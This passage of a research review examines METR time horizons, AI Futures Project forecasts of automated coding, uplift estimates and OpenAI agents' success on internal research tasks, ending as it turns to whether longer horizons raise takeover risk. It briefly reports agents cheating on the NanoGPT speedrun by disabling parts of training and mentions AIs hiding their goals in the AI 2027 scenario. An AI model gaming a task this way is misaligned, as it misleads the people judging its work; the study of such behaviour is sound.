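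None of the changes moves the date for a one-month horizon by more than about three months, but the dates for a ten-year horizon span more than three years. Someone who thinks a one-month horizon is enough for automation can therefore largely ignore the causes of growth, but they matter if automation requires a ten-year horizon, as Lifland thinks.

The order of events would help distinguish the causes. A shortage of computing power should slow growth in companies' spending first and growth in horizons later, within months in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If horizons grow more slowly in 2027 while spending keeps rising as fast as before, the likelier cause is that further reinforcement learning is yielding smaller gains. A shortage of long training tasks should slow every company at a similar horizon, even if they reach it at different times, and should slow progress most on tasks where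 success is hard to score. If AI is speeding up its own development, horizons should grow faster than increases in spending and staff would explain.

These signs may take a while to become clear. At the end of 2027, the horizon would be about 470 hours if nothing changes and 230 if the gains from reinforcement learning run out at the start of that year. That factor of two is smaller than the possible error in the human times, but it would grow to a factor of four a year later. The growth rate on a single suite could show the difference sooner, since errors shared by all the human times don't affect it. But METR would need that suite to stay usable through those years, with tasks that take people several hundred hours each.

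## Why did the forecasters come to rely less on horizons?

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the two methods behind *AI 2027* with a single model that depended more on METR's measurements. Less than a year later, its forecasters were using mostly other evidence to estimate when research would be automated.

The AI Futures Model predicts when the leading company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecaster first chooses the 80% horizon that such an AI would need. The model then calculates how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by a factor for better algorithms) would produce that horizon, and when a company will reach that amount. The group called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and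 Witkin quotes this in his attack on the graph.

The forecasters still had to guess the required horizon. Kokotajlo's central estimate was three years of working time, and Lifland's was 125 years. The gap is 5.4 doublings, which would take two and a half years at the 5.5 months per doubling that both men then assumed. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, a reader argued that the requirement should be lower because METR tests models with basic agent software, while a company could build tools that break large jobs into parts that are easy to check. The respondent accepted that this might justify lowering the figure a bit.

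Another reader, a physicist, objected to superexponential growth, and Kokotajlo answered with a simple model. Suppose that a person's performance after working for time t is h₀ + ht, and an AI's is a₀ + at. The AI begins ahead (a₀ is greater than h₀) but gains less from each further hour (a is less than h). The person catches up at

t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

and this is the AI's horizon. If the AI starts 10 points ahead and people gain 10 points an hour, an AI that gains 5 points an hour has a horizon of two hours. At 9 points an hour the horizon is 10 hours, at 9.9 it is 100 hours, and at 10 it is infinite. Steady improvement in how well an AI uses its time would therefore make horizons grow faster and faster.

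The physicist replied that performance does not rise in a straight line. Extra computation usually brings shrinking gains, and eventually none. He expected horizons to keep growing exponentially, and thought an 80% horizon of one month might already be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were too simple, but said curves gave the same qualitative result. He also said it was reasonable to combine steady growth with a lower horizon requirement, as the physicist had, and pointed out that the model allows for this. The same measurements could therefore support very different dates.

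### Horizons on schedule, uplift behind

In February 2026, the group checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated, for each numerical prediction, how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's and raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. The result depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

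Individual results varied a lot. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical *AI 2027*-speed run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve on the scenario's website.

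Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it, was behind schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo had come to think AI helped less in early 2025 than they had assumed, and their estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Horizons had kept pace with a typical run of the model, but by the forecasters' own estimates, research had not sped up as predicted.

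In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in a year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which shifted the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

### April 2026: a faster trend and a lower bar

Two months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's TH1.1 suite and added results for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

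Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. If horizons double steadily from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of a little over an hour, the faster growth rate means they reach his old target about a year and a half sooner, and lowering the target takes off another six months. The full model also allows for superexponential growth and help from AI, so these figures only show the relative size of the two changes.

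METR's measurements supported the first change. The second was a judgement, which Kokotajlo attributed to how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. That is a sensible reason to change one's mind, but it shows that the target was only loosely based on data. If a strong model can lead a forecaster to lower the target, as well as come closer to reaching it, the forecast depends partly on the impressions that the horizon was supposed to replace.

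Kokotajlo and colleagues still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about automated coding. They also cited the rapid adoption of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner.

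### August 2026: measuring the speed-up instead

By August, the group had two alternatives to horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons for wanting them, both from the December discussion: the target is unknown, and the shape of the curve is disputed. The new version of the model can estimate the required effective compute from coding uplift, which the authors prefer, or from AI companies' revenue.

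A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers: today's uplift (u), the uplift at which coding counts as automated (U), and the time in which the gain from AI doubles (D). An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain is u − 1. If that gain grows exponentially, the wait is

wait = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

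The choice of target affects the date much less here than it did for horizons. Using the full model's central value, an uplift of 32 instead of 20, would delay the date by less than four months. Today's uplift is harder to determine, so the next table changes only that and keeps Kokotajlo's other two values.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Evidence for a figure of this size | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
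| 1.04 | Bottom of the range in a METR study of developers | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of that range | May 2029 |
| 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's central estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's survey figure is probably too high. The survey also affects the doubling time, since staff had reported an uplift of only 1.25 seven months earlier. Going from 1.25 to 4 multiplies the gain by 12, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference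 to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, such as three, the doubling time stays the same and only the starting point is wrong, as with shared errors in METR's human times. But employees may exaggerate more as the models become more impressive, and then the doubling time would be wrong too.

Other surveys are little help. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. By those answers, the gain doubled in about seven months over the past year and would take about 20 months to double again. The value of someone's work is not the same as their coding speed, but if coding uplift grew at these two rates from Kokotajlo's starting point, the Automated Coder would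 arrive in early 2029 or late 2033. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Companies can measure output instead of asking staff for their opinions, but output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, if each line is as useful and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

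Revenue at least measures what customers pay. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth in combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of the acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. It is unclear whether Anthropic can sustain that rate as the largest company. Revenue also depends on prices and competition, so its link to automated coding is indirect.

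The authors found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is modest support for the forecast, because the same people chose the inputs and the same model turned them into dates. After weighting the methods, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The new anchors changed the reasoning more than the forecast, and the authors described their timelines as only slightly shorter.

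### METR's study inside Anthropic

All three anchors estimate indirectly how much AI speeds up AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR published an attempt to measure the speed-up at one company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

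METR based its main public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the company's score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had accelerated by a factor of about 2, and said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

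Unreleased models account for part of this result. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed.

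The choice of comparison matters even more. Across METR's alternative analyses, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its models' real ability at the time, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, the comparison with Anthropic's own past is less reliable. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in more open-ended work.

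METR then guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

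Imas and Garicano attribute the recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, which might also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation, the most obvious of these inputs, was not the cause. But a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR had data on some of these, and its 80% figure does not rule them out as causes. That figure is a judgement about causes, and it deserves less confidence than the finding that test scores rose faster.

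Outsiders cannot check that judgement properly. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

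Anthropic's earlier account gives METR's estimate some support. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

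### The November forecast

Five days after METR's study, the forecasters revised their dates again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that METR's figures imply an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result, since METR's index grew 1.9 times as fast as before and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives only about 1.3.

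Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires an employee uplift much larger than 1.7, because progress also depends on computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, as the April 2025 forecast assumed, that half would have to run 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Employees would need a still larger uplift if they spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

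By this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the same group had estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The August forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November.

That miss does not mean METR measured horizons badly. In April, Kokotajlo had estimated that they were doubling every four months, close to the 3.6 months that The Information later reported for METR's new suite. He and his colleagues had underestimated how much research would speed up while people were still doing much of the work. A forecast built around the horizon needed for full automation can miss this speedup, because AI can make a company considerably faster before it can replace anyone. But the August model also used uplift and revenue,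 and its forecast was just as wrong, so the episode is no evidence that those anchors work better. Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's settings and structure to explain the error but reached no firm conclusion.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

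| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

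Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. It matters more for this milestone than for the Automated Coder, because people are still useful for deciding what to try once AI can write all the code. The straight-line method assumes AI will not speed up research any further. The filtered model allows further speedup and usually starts with better research taste, so it gives an earlier date. In a typical run, AI already has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

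The February 2027 date needs the most caution. Very few runs of the original model reached an acceleration of 1.7 by November, so the filter keeps runs in which AI progress was already unusually fast, and those tend to stay fast. When Lifland and colleagues also required the acceleration to be only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They also used the filtered runs to help choose plausible settings for the research-taste method, so the filtered runs and that method are not independent checks.

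The dates based on reported uplift and automation levels don't depend on METR's 1.7, and they still fall between late 2027 and mid-2028. The uplift method, which the group preferred in August, now gives the latest date. Both methods rely on information from inside companies, where the authors think employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. But they also think that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious.

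Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's study after paying too little attention to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress. He also warns that when growth is accelerating, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the predicted date substantially.

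## Do horizons on test tasks predict performance in real AI research?

Any forecast that starts from METR's measurements assumes that agents that do well on test tasks will also do well on an AI company's own research. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Google published success rates for work their staff had given to agents, which let outsiders start to check this assumption. Agents at these companies often fail on tasks far shorter than those they complete in METR's tests. How fast they are improving at this work depends on how reliable they need to be.

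### METR's own checks

METR knew that its tasks were tidier than real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgements. In his critique, Witkin quotes other differences that METR listed: no task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalise mistakes.

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness, using 16 features common in hard real-world work, such as scarce resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their success rates rose at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones. Transcripts of failed runs also showed that agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

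This suggests that messiness makes horizons shorter without slowing their growth. However, a program scores even the messiest of these tasks, so the comparison covers only part of the range between a tidy test and a real project. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out much slower growth on the tasks that automating a software engineer's job would require. Their results are also old, since the best model they tested was o3.

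The researchers also had agents attempt the changes to METR's own code that had taken contractors 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The models could not have seen these changes in training. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. Work at the limit of a two-hour horizon would therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

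The choice of whose time to count can affect the trend in horizons as well as their level. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. The time labels in SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. The researchers suspect that these labels fall furthest below contractors' times on the easiest tasks, which would make early models look weaker than they were and growth look faster.

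Passing an automatic test is also easier than writing code that a project's maintainers will accept. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. If they rejected half at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would succeed only half the time, so it would have no 80% horizon.

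That is probably too harsh, since very small changes give a maintainer less to object to, and some rejected work may need only a few minutes of tidying. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so a fair comparison would judge the human baselines the same way. Still, a horizon based on automatic tests is weak evidence of how much finished work an agent can deliver.

### What agents finish at OpenAI

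OpenAI's figures come from tasks its researchers gave to agents in the course of their work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both the lengths and the outcomes are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts cases into categories, to judge whether agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably take, without timing anyone. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish and left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, so the two reports' figures are not strictly comparable.

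Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the work that is hardest to judge, so even this data may lean towards tasks with a clear result, though much less than METR's suite does.

In the September data, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. The November report presents its figures as work that agents complete on their own. An agent that finishes a task after one good hint is useful to a researcher, but it has not shown that it could finish without the hint.

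The kind of task makes a large difference. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), one for technical questions and one for building environments.

| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
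| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories of work between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Researchers decide what to delegate to agents, and their choices change as the models improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these changes may explain part of the rise in success rates. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would bias the success rate upward, or they may now trust agents with harder tasks of the same length, which would bias it downward.

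### A working week or 16 minutes?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses this data to argue that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart, covering only one period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming the horizon doubles with every five points, give 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as Naam's figures.

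Those two longer figures are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, rather than 33 times. Later models would probably have scored higher, so the true ratio is likely higher than 15, but nobody has measured the nine-hour horizon that the ratio of 33 depends on.

These figures are lower than those in the headlines partly because they require 80% success. Press reports give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of a working week, about 150 times as long as 16 minutes, but that is at 50% success. METR's own figures are also much shorter at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of nearly 11.

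METR's formula gives a rough 50% horizon for OpenAI's agents. Suppose that a typical task in the shorter group takes 2.8 hours and one in the longer group takes 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. Success rates of 46% and 35% then imply

β = (ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65)) / ln 2 ≈ 0.66

The 50% horizon is about 2 hours 13 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because the calculation extends a line from two points down to much shorter tasks, and he adjusted OpenAI's reported rates upwards. On these numbers, a working week is 18 times as long as the 50% horizon, and using the 80% horizon instead makes the gap 8 times larger.

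Naam's ratio of 33 compares two 80% horizons, so the 80% requirement alone cannot have produced it. But impossible requests shorten a horizon more when the required success rate is high. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers hand over cannot succeed, however short they are, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope from the earlier o3 example, this shortens its 80% horizon by four-fifths but its 50% horizon by only a third. Naam adjusts for such requests and says the uncertainty about them does not change his conclusions much, but a small mistake in the adjustment would greatly alter the 80% horizon.

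The difference between expert and newcomer time could account for more. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who knows the company's code, the tasks would take METR's contractors 5 to 18 times as long. The 16 minutes would become 80 minutes to nearly five hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. The 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would become 11 to 40 hours, or up to a full working week.

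Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, but points out that his gaps are larger. Dividing them by ten still leaves a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in human times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is not much smaller. But if OpenAI's classifier already estimates times for a newcomer, the difference between expert and newcomer times explains none of the gap.

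The selection of tasks could explain the rest of the gap between OpenAI's work and the benchmark-based estimates, or even all of it. If monitoring training runs and writing inference code take equally long, the difference between their success rates (79% and 25%) equals a 40-fold difference in horizon on the October slope, which is as large as the whole gap. With the same model, a company would look close to METR's trend if its researchers mostly delegated monitoring, and far behind it if they mostly delegated inference code.

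All of Naam's gap could therefore come from differences in what the two figures measure, even if METR's tests contain no mistakes. The data do not show how much each difference contributes. Naam is still right that someone who hears that AI can finish a week's work, and gives an agent a week of a researcher's normal duties, will usually be disappointed. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original, easier-to-check suite, and that people disagree about what the difference means.

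The gap matters less for forecasts that already allow for it. Replacing Lifland's factor of 20 with Naam's 33 adds 0.7 of a doubling, or less than three months at the recent rate. Applying Naam's factor to a forecast that made no allowance adds five doublings, or about a year and a half.

### Is the gap growing?

More importantly, Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If performance on real work falls further behind performance on tests every month, a fixed adjustment can't correct a forecast based on the tests.

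OpenAI's success rates support him at 80%, but not at lower levels of reliability. Applying the same calculation to March, when the rates were 23% and 13%, gives the following horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 40 min | just under 4 months |

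The doubling times differ because the curve became flatter. Agents got much better at the longer tasks, while their estimated reliability on short ones barely improved.

Benchmark scores imply a growth rate similar to that of the 35% horizon, at the bottom of the table. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. At five points per doubling, this predicts that the 80% horizon would double 1.9 times in seven months. In the table, the 80% horizon doubled only 0.4 times, the 50% horizon 1.4 times and the 35% horizon 1.9 times.

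The slow growth of the 80% horizon is the least certain of these findings. Both groups of tasks take at least two hours, so horizons of 13 and 16 minutes are far below that range, and a change in which tasks researchers delegate could alter the curve's slope. Naam also found slow growth at 80%, using a longer monthly series. A fixed share of impossible requests would also produce this pattern, because it would keep an agent from becoming reliable on short tasks, however capable the agent became.

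Which row matters depends on what the agent is for. A researcher who can quickly check an answer and discard a bad one can benefit from an agent that succeeds 35 or 50% of the time. Replacing that researcher requires much more reliability, because nobody would be there to catch the failures. Checking is also often slow. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. On these numbers, AI could considerably speed up research well before companies can do without their researchers. This pattern also surprised the AI Futures Project's forecasters in November.

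### Testing research judgement

METR's original tasks and OpenAI's success rates give little evidence of whether agents can decide what is worth researching. The judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November test this more directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments.

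METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to want to use it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

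METR has also tried to measure research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the human achieves more on larger ones. The budget includes the cost of the human's time, the AI model and the computing power for experiments.

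METR estimated the human effort behind progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work. The contributors said most of that time went into ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain would cost roughly $2,500, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

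The agents started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. A human would need about $3,750 to gain 1.5%, so Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon is at most that much. METR estimated the models' expenditure horizons at $0 to $3,300.

The expenditure horizon of $3,300 is small compared with the $250,000 that METR estimates for all the human effort on the speedrun. But at METR's rate, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, and Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the best models in this experiment, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The expenditure horizon is therefore consistent with the time horizons of that generation. It also shows how little an agent adds after it has used up the easy improvements, which a pass-or-fail result on a task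 of fixed length would not show.

The ideas varied in quality. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of them could in principle go into the project, and called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one", but most of the rest were small adjustments to settings. Some agents cheated, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or any later model, so the result may already understate what agents can do.

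The experiment also didn't test people working with agents, which is how most researchers use AI. People who know when to use an agent and when to stop might do better than either the agent or a person working alone, although The Decoder notes that in earlier METR studies, people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. Such spending can make sense even if an agent's expenditure horizon is only $3,300, because that limit applies to a single problem and a researcher can spread the money across many.

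On TasteVal, another test of research judgement, the best model beat the human baseline.

These results conflict partly because the tests set different standards. To beat a human baseline, a model only has to do better than the people who took the same test. METR's staff judged an evaluation by whether they could use it, and many evaluations designed by people would fail that test too. The speedrun set the highest standard, because agents had to improve on a record that volunteers had spent nearly two years refining, and do it more cheaply than a person. A model could be better than a typical researcher at judging ideas and still do badly on both of METR's tests.

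Training probably contributes as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can easily use reinforcement learning in those fields because programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, and METR gave a similar warning about its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. But training cannot explain everything, because the agents gained very little on speedruns, which a program can time exactly.

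The source of a company's ideas is further evidence of whether agents can direct research. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas, and the models only helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, Infobae reports that researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

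In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. So they value agents highly as assistants, but many still think agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to check before building on it. One who thought people were still better at coming up with ideas had no confidence that this would last.

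## Does a longer horizon mean more of the agency that a takeover needs?

OpenAI's researchers still decide what their agents work on. Even an agent that devised all its own experiments would be pursuing a goal the company had chosen, whereas the AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027* have their own goals and hide them. A month-long horizon could therefore make an AI very good at its job without making it any more likely to seize control. Whether longer horizons make a takeover more likely depends on which parts of agency long tasks require and on how training for them affects an AI's goals.

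### The parts of agency

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, limits its argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, which Carlsmith calls agentic planning. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people and their surroundings. An agent can plan a large software project well without strategic awareness, because the project doesn't depend on who controls the company's computers.

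*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can reach a goal without being told how, if it affects the world with no human in between, if its designers trained it towards a definite objective, and if it plans over long periods. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on autonomy (how far they act without outside direction), efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality. It gives each system a profile instead of a single score because a system can be high on one dimension and low on another. A driverless taxi, for instance, can drive through traffic by itself but can do little else.

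The table sets these terms against what a horizon test involves.

| Part of agency | Closest terms in the three accounts | Role in a horizon test |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agentic planning, long-term planning, goal complexity | Long tasks depend on it, but the score doesn't isolate it |
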